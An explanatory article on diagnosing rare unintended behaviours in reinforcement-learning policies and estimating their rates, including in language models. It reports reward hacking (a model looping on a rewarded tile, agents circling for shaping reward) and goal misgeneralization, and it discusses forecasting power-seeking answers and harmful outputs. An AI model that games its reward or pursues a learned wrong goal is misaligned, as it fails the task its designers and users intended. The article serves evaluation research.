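# Rare, unintended behaviours in trained reinforcement-learning policies and their relation to reward design

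## What a rare unintended behaviour is and what can cause it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. A program trained this way can do well on average and still do something nobody wanted once in a thousand runs, or once in a million. Such behaviour is hard to study because it is rare, and hard to explain because different faults in training can produce the same behaviour.

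In a hypothetical example, a simulated warehouse robot has to pick up a crate, carry it across the floor and set it down at a loading dock. It succeeds in 997 out of 1,000 runs. In the other three, it reaches the dock and then drives in circles beside it until time runs out.

The robot's *state* at any moment is its situation, including where it stands, what it carries, and where the shelves and other vehicles are. An *action* is one choice, such as a step forward or a turn. The *policy* is the trained rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state, so the same policy can choose different actions in the same state. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from start to end. With a language model, the prompt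 and the text so far serve as the state, and each new piece of text is an action.

The *training reward* is the number that the training algorithm receives. This robot gets 10 points for a delivery and half a point for each step that brings it nearer to the dock. The half point is a *shaping reward*, which designers add because more frequent rewards can speed up learning, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains. The *intended task* is what the designers want the robot to do, which is to deliver crates promptly. The reward code may not match it.

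Training aims at the *return*, the total reward over a rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A robot two steps from the dock that goes straight in collects $0.5 + 0.99 \times 10.5$, or about 10.9 points. The *value function* gives the return to expect on average from each state under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is how much more than that average the robot can expect if it takes this action first.

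*Visitation frequency* is how often the policy reaches a given state. Theorists mostly use a discounted version, which gives early visits more weight, but plain counts are safer for rare events because discounting can mislead. In a two-state engine-replacement problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best policy spends 33.3% of its time in the second state, and the discounted figure is 31.0%. That gap is harmless, but discounting can distort the frequency of late states much more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit at step 500 carries less than 1% of the weight of a visit at the start, so a state that arises only late in long rollouts has a discounted frequency near zero.

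### One rate, two ways to produce it

The overall rate of a behaviour is a sum over states. For a single action, the share of time that a policy spends taking the action in state $s$ equals the share of time it spends in $s$, times the probability of the action there. Circling lasts many steps, so it is easier to count by rollout. Let $s$ be the state in which the robot first comes within five metres of the dock, $d(s)$ the share of rollouts that arrive in that state, and $p(b \mid s)$ the probability that circling (behaviour $b$) follows. Then

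$$\text{rate}(b) = \sum_s d(s)\, p(b \mid s).$$

The first factor describes the situation and the second the response.

Suppose a forklift stands beside the dock in 0.3% of runs, and the robot circles in 98% of those runs and 0.006% of the others. The overall rate is $0.003 \times 0.98 + 0.997 \times 0.00006 \approx 0.0030$, or three per thousand. Now suppose instead that forklifts have no effect on the circling. The robot arrives from the north aisle in 60% of runs and circles in one in 200 of those. The overall rate is $0.6 \times 0.005 = 0.003$, again three per thousand.

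These two robots would look the same in a test of average performance. But if we take one recorded run that ended in circling and restart it 1,000 times from the moment of arrival, the first robot will circle about 980 times and the second about five. In a new building where forklifts are at the dock ten times as often, the first robot's rate rises to almost 30 per thousand and the second's doesn't change, though both policies are the same as before. A rate is therefore always specific to a policy and a distribution of situations. The same holds for language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe resource consumption in twelve models and found that the estimates varied substantially with the model and the distribution of prompts.

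Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the same distinction for text. Their *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the behaviour, and for many queries they found it was above zero but below 0.01. They derive three measures from it. The first is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ sampled queries, and the second is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. Both detect risk concentrated in particular queries, as in the forklift example. The third is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries, answered once each, produces the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because small probabilities add up over many queries. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), current safety tests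 concentrate on which inputs cause harm and disregard rare outputs to any one input. If so, those tests would tend to find cases like the forklift but miss cases like the north aisle.

The split depends on how finely the state is described. Suppose the robot circles whenever sunlight hits its left camera, but the log does not record sunlight. A near-certain response to a rare situation will then look like a rare response to a common one. If the policy always picks the same action in the same state and the simulator has no randomness, every $p(b \mid s)$ is 0 or 1, and the behaviour is rare only because the situation is rare. If the response still looks random under those conditions, the log is missing a variable.

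### Three explanations and a neutral case

A *coverage failure* is a bad action in a state that the policy visited too rarely during training to learn the right one. Jueng (2026) gives a small example in *Q-Learning Lab*, training a simple learner for 50,000 episodes on a five-by-five grid, where the best policy can be computed exactly. Across ten *seeds* (random starting points of a training run), the learner chose a best action in 98.5% of states on average. The remaining errors were in states far from the start, which it rarely visited.

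Gaps in example data can do the same to a language model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic model trained on example cases from which the researchers had removed 70% of the high-risk emergencies. It scored +0.337 overall but −0.285 on high-risk cases, and it ordered emergency treatment in 21% of sampled runs. When the researchers removed every high-risk example, the model never ordered emergency treatment. This weakness came from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, but later reinforcement learning starts from the abilities and weaknesses that supervised training leaves.

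For the warehouse robot, a coverage failure predicts that circling begins in states that are scarce in the training logs. The movement there will probably look aimless and differ from seed to seed, and practice in those states should cure it. (The term has a narrower use in the theory of learning from fixed datasets. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts coverage failure with "misspecification", and means by that a wrong family of functions for the learner, not a wrong reward.)

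Sometimes the robot circles competently but in the wrong situation. Suppose that during training a forklift stood at the dock only when the dock was busy, and driving a loop until the forklift left was a sensible way to wait. The policy may have learned to loop when a forklift is present, although the designers wanted it to wait when the dock is busy. If so, the robot would also loop when somebody parks a forklift beside a free dock. The forklift's presence would then be a *learned condition*, a feature of the situation on which the policy's behaviour has come to depend. If this is the cause, the robot should circle wherever the forklift is and stop when it is removed, even if everything else stays the same.

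The best-known examples involve learning the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that name for a system that does well in training but then competently pursues an undesired goal, and they stress that this can happen even if the designers specified the task correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was meant to collect a coin but learned to run to the end of the level, because the two went together during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from incompetence in new situations, and warns that measures which usually improve generalisation may not help with a wrong goal, or may make the problem worse. A learned condition can also be much narrower than a goal, such as the presence of a painted stripe on a forklift.

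The third explanation, a *reward effect*, is a behaviour that training made more common because the training reward scored it above the alternatives. Whether the robot's reward does this depends on the reward for a step *away* from the dock, which has not been specified so far. If each such step loses half a point, a loop earns roughly nothing, far less than the 10.9 points for going straight in. If it loses nothing, a loop of eight steps, four of them inward, earns 2 points, an average of a quarter of a point per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, circling without end is then worth about $0.25 / (1 - 0.99) = 25$, more than delivery. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the same loop is worth only about 5, less than delivery, so whether the robot does better by circling depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent that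 loops endlessly at an intermediate target for a similar reason, and a simulated bicycle that rode in circles is an older case.

The reward could favour circling even though the robot does it only three times in a thousand. Training strengthens only behaviour that the policy tries, and a robot that learned early to drive straight in may seldom try a loop. In that case, circling should become more frequent as training continues. Alternatively, the reward may favour circling only in certain corners of the floor. In both cases, rollouts that circle should earn a higher return than rollouts that deliver from the same state, and more training from that state should make circling more frequent. If the cause were a coverage failure, more training there should make circling less frequent.

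Behaviour can also be *reward-neutral*, meaning that the training reward neither favours nor penalises it, so training leaves it free to drift. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box. If its objective covers only the box, what happens to a vase in the way does not affect its reward. Suppose the warehouse robot is rewarded only for deliveries and the dock door will stay shut for another minute. Standing still and circling then earn the same reward, so the circling rate should differ between seeds and wander during training without a trend.

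Real training runs show this kind of drift. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) trained treatment policies for sepsis patients from several seeds. The policies differed in how they gave vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, yet their estimated values were similar, though this does not prove that the treatments were equally good for patients. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that a policy playing the game Pong can keep changing its choices in inconsequential states after it already plays almost perfectly. But the same paper found that most changes of preferred action were not swaps between equivalent actions, so drift is a poor default explanation.

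### Failure at the task and failure at the reward

"Unintended" means unintended by the designers, so the intended task is the only standard for judging it. "Failure" is more ambiguous, because a rollout can fail at the task, at the training reward, or at both. Leike and colleagues made this distinction by giving each of their test grids two scores, a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score for what the designers want. In one grid, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal, and the hidden score subtracts 10 points if it has pushed a box into a corner on the way. An agent that takes the short route and corners the box therefore earns full reward while failing at the intended task.

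Confusing the two standards is probably the most common error in diagnosis, and Jueng admits to having made it. In the five-by-five grid, the goal pays 10 points and lies eight steps from the start, a pit lies four steps away, each ordinary step costs 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. When Jueng changed the pit from a penalty to a reward of 5 points, the learner ended in a pit in all ten seeds. Jueng at first took this for an agent exploiting a bad reward, but the learner was failing to maximise the reward as written. The pit route is worth only $0.95^3 \times 5$ minus about 0.3 for the steps, or 4.0, while the goal route is worth 6.38. Because the pit was near and ended the episode, the learner rarely discovered the goal. With a pit reward of 20 points, the pit route is worth 16.86 and the best possible policy heads for the pit, as the learner again did in all ten seeds. The best policy switches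 from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. The learner's behaviour looks the same at 5 and 20 points, but the remedy is more exploration in the first case and a different reward in the second.

Reward played a part even in the 5-point case, so it was not purely a coverage failure. The learner settled on a pit because the 5 points beat everything else it had tried, and it had explored too little to compare the pit with the goal. Reward and coverage seem to combine in the same way in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which tested language models in text versions of the Leike grids. In a boat race, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a rewarded tile, which Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 points of visible reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps, averaged 24.07, so the loop was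 the worse choice by the visible reward too. Neither model had trained on that grid. When Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models on such grids, visible reward rose but the hidden score did not improve. They attribute this to exploration, because the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a locally rewarding strategy before they had found the safe one.

High reward with little success at the task only justifies a closer look. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses an automatic warning that triggers when average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. The paper calls this rule a heuristic rather than proof of reward hacking, and reports false alarms in some environments.

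Learned conditions and reward effects can also look alike. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a stand-in reward that works well in training but not elsewhere produces much the same failures as a wrong goal learned from a perfect reward. The two can occur together. In the warehouse, looping could increase the robot's total reward if steps away from the dock carried no penalty. The robot might have discovered the loop only near forklifts during training, so that the forklift became the cue for it. Repainting the forklift would stop the circling for a while, but the reward would still reinforce the next loop the robot discovered.

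### The order of work

An explanation should predict what a change will do. *FARL* (2026), an automated system for designing reinforcement-learning set-ups, applies this idea to a robot that touches an object but rarely moves it to the target. The robot may be rewarded for approaching the object without contact, in which case a new reward should make it hold on longer. Or its observations may not show where the target is, in which case new observations should lead to more movement towards it.

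Before considering any of the three explanations, Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, advises testing the simulator and the logs of rewards and actions, and doing so before changing the algorithm, since a safety layer, for instance, may replace the policy's action with another one. The investigator then needs to find the behaviour often enough to estimate its rate and to save the states in which it begins, because every later test restarts from those states. Training logs then show whether training reached them. Next, the investigator changes the scene one feature at a time to look for a learned condition. The investigator also calculates whether the shaping terms reward the behaviour and checks whether training made it more common. Experiments that change one suspected cause and hold the others fixed can then distinguish between the remaining explanations. The investigator fixes the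 problem last, then counts the behaviour again on the saved states and on new ones.

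## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

The simplest way to look for a rare behaviour is to run the policy many times from ordinary starts and count. This requires no guess about where the failures lie, but it becomes expensive quickly. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. That chance falls to 5% when

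$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so $n$ runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A tester who watches the warehouse robot make 1,000 clean deliveries can conclude only that it circles in fewer than about three runs per thousand. Its actual rate is three per thousand, so about one tester in 20 would see no circling at all in 1,000 runs.

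Estimating a failure rate precisely takes more runs than finding the first failure. The relative standard error of a rate based on $k$ observed failures is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 32% for ten failures and 10% for a hundred. Observing a hundred failures takes about 33,000 runs if the failure rate is three per thousand, and about 100 million if it is one per million.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/n$ rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the car was worth releasing.

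The same problem appears in simulation, where runs are easy to repeat. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and the finished agent fell about once in 110,000. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall therefore requires about 330,000 test episodes (solving $(1 - 1/110{,}000)^n = 0.05$ for $n$), more than training took. When they used random testing to compare 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36 against each other.

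### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues propose learning which starts are dangerous from earlier versions of the same policy, which fail more often. Let $x$ be the part of the situation that a tester can choose, such as the humanoid's joint positions at the start, and let $f(x)$ be the probability that a run from $x$ fails. The tester cannot control the remaining randomness, which comes from the policy and the simulator. If the tester knew $f$, the quickest way to see a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the start where $f$ is highest.

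To approximate $f$, they logged each training episode's start, the version of the policy (how far training had progressed and how much random exploration was switched on), and whether the episode ended in failure. They then trained a neural network to predict failure from the start and the version. To test the final policy, they drew a batch of ordinary starts, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until the policy failed. Because each batch is new, a wrong prediction about one start wastes only one run. And because every start comes from the ordinary distribution, any failure they find could occur in normal use.

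A simplified case shows why failures of earlier policy versions help in finding failures of the final one. Suppose the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how hard the starting state $x$ is and $h$ measures how weak policy version $\theta$ is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it supplies 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The final version's $h$ remains hard to estimate, but the search only needs to rank starting states, and $h$ is the same for all of them.

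For the median humanoid, the search found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed 110,000, a reduction of about 3,100-fold. In a driving simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, the search needed about five episodes instead of 1,000, and the median reduction was 198-fold. The humanoid search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method, rerunning every start that caused a failure during training, took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. For one humanoid it found nothing, because the policy had learned to handle those starts but still failed from others.

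The method assumes that the final policy fails in much the same way as earlier versions, and Uesato and colleagues say that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. The assumption seems reasonable for a coverage failure, since a starting state that training seldom reached is likely to cause failures in both early and late versions. It is much weaker for a reward effect that emerges late in training. If the warehouse robot began circling only in the last tenth of training, most of the log would contain no circling, and a predictor trained on it would have little to learn from.

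### Turning found failures into a rate

A search deliberately picks difficult starts, so the share of its runs that fail says nothing about how often the policy fails in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting the runs. The tester draws starts from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, and then weights each failure by how common its start really is compared with how often $q$ produces it. If $P(x)$ is the probability of start $x$ in ordinary use, and $c_i$ is 1 when run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

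$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i .$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. A run starts at $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and fails from there with probability $f(x)$, and each failure contributes $P(x)/q(x)$. Multiplying these three terms and summing over starts cancels $q$ and leaves $\sum_x P(x) f(x)$, which is the true failure rate. This works for any $q$ that gives nonzero probability to every start from which the policy can fail.

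The choice of $q$ affects only the precision. The variance of one run's contribution is $\sum_x P(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ minus the square of the true rate, and the distribution that makes it smallest is

$$q^*(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)} .$$

The formula uses a square root because failure from a given start is random. A start that always leads to failure deserves extra runs, but so does one that leads to failure once in 10,000 runs, if it is common enough to matter. Relative to how often each start normally occurs, the formula samples the first 100 times as heavily as the second, instead of 10,000 times. In practice, the tester draws an ordinary start and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, using the predictor's output for $f$.

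In the forklift version of the warehouse robot example, a forklift stands at the dock in 0.3% of runs, and the robot circles in 98% of those runs and 0.006% of the others. If the tester can decide where the forklift stands, then under the best $q$ it is at the dock in about 28% of runs. Each failure with a forklift at the dock then has a weight of about 0.011, and each failure without one has a weight of about 1.4. In 1,000 runs the tester should see about 272 failures with a forklift there and most likely none without. The weighted total is 3 on average, and dividing it by 1,000 gives the true failure rate of 0.003. The variance is about 1/28 of what it is with random testing, so the tester needs about 1/28 as many runs for the same precision.

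Choosing the starts reduces the number of runs much less with the other robot. It arrives from the north aisle in 60% of runs, circles in one in 200 of those, and never circles elsewhere. The tester's best option is to start every run in the north aisle and multiply the result by 0.6, which cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of only 1.7. Careful choice of starts therefore helps a lot when the situation is rare, but very little when a common situation occasionally produces a rare response.

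Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes importance sampling and random testing needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. In driving, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. Importance sampling reduced the number of episodes by at most 34-fold, much less than the reduction in the search for a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to include every important kind of failure.

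The main danger is a starting condition that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. A sample of realistic size will usually contain no failures from that condition, so the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally the sample will include one, and its very large weight will make the estimate jump. Uesato and colleagues argue that training their predictor on weaker policies reduces this danger, because it tends to make the predictor overestimate risk. They also suggest running random tests alongside and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

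### Searching for situations that cause failure

Other methods search for the situations in which an agent performs worst, without estimating how often those situations occur. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that had to find a goal in a 3D maze and had reached human-level performance on average. They changed the maze layouts step by step to make the agents do worse. The agents eventually failed to find the goal even in surprisingly simple mazes, and mazes that defeated one agent also defeated others, including some with significantly different architectures. Failures caused by an accident of one training run would probably not transfer between agents, so this result suggests a shared cause, such as the mazes they trained on, though it doesn't identify which.

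In *search-based testing*, a method from software engineering, a program varies the settings of a test, scores each run by how close it came to failure, and builds new tests from those that came closest. Many of these tools use the agent's reward as the score, on the assumption that low reward means the agent was close to failing.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained agent's rewards are high almost everywhere, so they give a search for failures little guidance. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, every successful test earns the same reward, whether the pole nearly fell or barely moved.

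A search for low reward can also miss failures caused by a flawed reward. If the warehouse robot earns more by circling than by delivering, the search will steer away from runs in which it circles. The tester should instead score runs on the intended task, for example by the time until the crate reaches the dock.

Lin and colleagues guide the search for failures with a person's knowledge of what makes the task hard, instead of the reward. For each setting, the tester names the most difficult value, such as the highest initial speed of the cart. The program then places each new test as far as possible from earlier tests, giving priority to the difficult values. If earlier tests on a scale from 0 to 1 lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next one goes to 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the following one goes to 0.5. This method took less than half the testing effort of random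 testing.

Human ideas of difficulty are an imperfect guide to where agents fail. The simple mazes show this, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents succeeded at a hard task and failed at an easier one. Their method therefore also spreads its tests evenly across the space of settings. They found some failures that filled whole blocks of this space, which testing difficult values helps to find, and others that were isolated points, which even spacing helps to find.

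Another group of tools learns from the training log, as Uesato and colleagues did. One of them, INDAGO, trains a model on the configurations in which the agent failed during training and, according to *FairTest* (2026), detects 50% more failures than the previous best method. *DreamTest* (2026) builds on the same idea and points out that such comparisons can mislead in two ways. A configuration logged as a failure may no longer cause one because the policy has since improved, and a search that starts from recorded failures may only find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each configuration with the final agent and counts only new failures. The same precautions make sense when collecting cases for diagnosis.

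### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A language model starts from a prompt, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. But the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so a tester can measure how likely a bad answer is without waiting for one to appear.

Jones and colleagues use this to forecast behaviour at a scale they have not tested. Each query has an elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour in one sampled answer. In a set of 1,000 queries, these probabilities differ widely even when every sampled answer is harmless, and most of the risk often lies in the few highest. Jones and colleagues estimate how high the highest probability would be among 100,000 queries.

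To answer it, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for a broad class of distributions the top of the range follows a simple pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

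$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b .$$

They fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger $n$. On this line, $-\log p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-4}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-3}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ falls from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. The line therefore predicts a value of 2.25 at 10,000 queries, which is a probability of about 0.6%, and 1.69 at 100,000, or about 2%.

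Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of only the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

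The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke, by giving Claude different system prompts (standing instructions for a particular job) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

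A line fitted through ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a smaller trial with repeated sampling, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half. The experiments tested increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries, without changing the kind of query. The line no longer applies if users start to ask different things or attackers adapt to the model.

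### Estimating rare answers and rare prompts

Several methods from 2026 directly estimate the probability of rare failures. They differ mainly in whether they are used to find rare answers to a fixed prompt or rare prompts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that the open model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, the paper uses importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe copy of the model. It creates this copy by *steering*, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it generates an answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations on harmful and harmless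 examples. The copy often gives harmful answers, and each one is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

The weights become erratic if the two models differ too much, so the paper blends the copy with the original or switches to the original after the first few tokens. The method requires access to the model's parameters, a copy that produces the same kinds of harm as the original, and an accurate judge, since another language model decides which answers count as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a behaviour with a true rate of one in 10,000 will appear about 11 times as common as it is, and taking more samples will not correct the error.

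*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find rare outputs without building a second model. The method starts from one answer, keeps its first part, and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of some score. Repeating this thousands of times produces a chain of increasingly unusual answers, and a statistical correction recovers how probable such answers are under the original model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, using hard-to-read text as the rare event. The hardest-to-read completions consisted largely of one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model still gave many of them a high probability.

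Each answer in such a chain resembles the one before, so the chain can stay in one region and miss others. Dorman and colleagues discard chains that fail a convergence test, but doubling the chains' length still changed some of their smallest estimates by nearly as much as the estimates themselves. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the behaviour, so a tester would have to invent one for a behaviour that is either present or absent.

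*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare event occurs by resampling unfinished answers. The model writes many answers in parallel and stops at fixed checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. All the text comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

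But the grouping does determine the precision. In a test on toxic stories, grouping by a harm score alone did worse than direct sampling because the score was a poor guide early in the text. Grouping by the model's internal activations at first and by the harm score later did better than direct sampling, but for an event with a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, the standard deviation between runs was still $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, larger than the probability itself. Liu and colleagues report that the average over 40 runs was 4% off, against 35% for the steering method. These averages have standard errors of about 25% and 47%, so the comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

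Their method has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes later. They widened the event by lowering the threshold for toxicity, then reused the old samples to estimate its probability, which was actually $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. The steering method's estimate was 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on the original, narrower event, while estimates from the best versions of the new method were 1% to 2% off. Definitions often shift during a diagnosis as the investigator learns what the behaviour includes, so this advantage may matter more than a modest gain in efficiency.

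Unlike the methods described so far, which fix the prompt and look for rare answers, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* looks for rare prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, generates 40-token prompts by drawing random points and converting them into the nearest tokens of a small helper model. It then measures how severely each prompt affects the tested model, for example by the length of the answer. The open models always output the most likely next token, so each prompt had only one answer and all the rarity came from the prompts.

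RARETRAP estimates the probability of a very rare event by splitting it into several less rare ones. In one test, the event was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model first received 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of its answers exceeded 878 tokens. The method then made small changes to those prompts and kept only the variants whose answers stayed above 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this new set exceeded 1,719 tokens. Repeating the step with 1,719 tokens as the threshold gave a set whose longest tenth exceeded 8,118. After one more repetition, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is the product of these shares, $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimates agreed on average with direct sampling where the two could be compared, but RARETRAP makes no claim about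 accuracy for much rarer events.

| Method | What it samples | Access it needs | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Answers to one prompt, written by an unsafe copy | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Dorman and colleagues | Repeatedly rewritten answers to one prompt | Completions only | Reaches events orders of magnitude rarer with the same number of tokens |
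| Liu and colleagues | Partial answers to one prompt | Internal activations, for the best results | About half as many samples at best in the toxic-story test |
| *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* | Prompts | Prompts and answers only | 3,700 prompts for the Claude estimate; the same number of random prompts would yield about one case |

All of these methods are hard to check where they would be most useful, because the true probability is unknown there. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoided this problem by using very small models and a simple event, in which a particular token is the most likely next one after a random input. They took the true probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, from an earlier study that ran about four billion random inputs.

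Methods that searched through input text often found no input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Another method treated parts of the model's internal activations as independent, and its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method was closer on average, but some of its estimates were far too low because its assumed distribution of activations did not match the real one in the tails. Which method scored best depended on the penalty for underestimation. An engineer deciding whether a system is safe to release might reasonably prefer estimates that are too high. But if the bias changes with the rate, it can hide or exaggerate how much a repair has lowered that rate.

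### What an estimated rate applies to

An estimated rate can depend heavily on the choice of distribution. When RARETRAP had one of Nvidia's Nemotron models generate the prompts used to test it, 54.5% of them led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens. When a different model generated the prompts, only 0.93% did. The paper describes its results as controlled reference measures and says they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in use.

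Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a failure, so an estimate for one wording may be very wrong for another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with one wording and 28% with another.

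A reported rate should be accompanied by the policy version, the distribution of starts or prompts, the amount of randomness in the policy's choices, and the rule for deciding what counts as the behaviour. Comparisons between two training runs should also account for the uncertainty in each rate and for chance differences between seeds.

A coverage failure, a learned condition and a reward effect could all produce the same failure rate, so even an accurate rate is not enough to identify the cause.

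The failures themselves are more informative, but a search distorts how common each kind appears. In the importance-sampling example, forklifts are present in almost every failure, partly because the tester put them there. About 2% of all circling happens without a forklift when the failures are weighted correctly, but the unweighted share would be about one in 6,000, and the investigator could easily dismiss a second cause. Failures from random testing need no weighting, so some are worth keeping alongside those from a search.

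For each failure, the investigator should save the starting state, the policy version, the run's random seeds, the sampling weight and, if the simulator allows it, the full state just before the behaviour begins.

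## Checking whether training reached the state

Once the investigator has saved some failures, the easiest explanation to test is usually that training hardly ever reached the states where those failures begin, since much of the evidence is already in the training logs. This explanation is also likely, because standard training gives rare states very little weight.

### Why rare states count for so little

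Training adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise its expected return $J(\theta)$. Many algorithms do this by estimating the gradient, which is the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. Let $n(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$ in one rollout, discounted in the same way as rewards. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in that state and $A(s,a)$ its advantage. Under the *policy gradient theorem*,

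$$\nabla J = \sum_s n(s) \sum_a A(s,a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid s).$$

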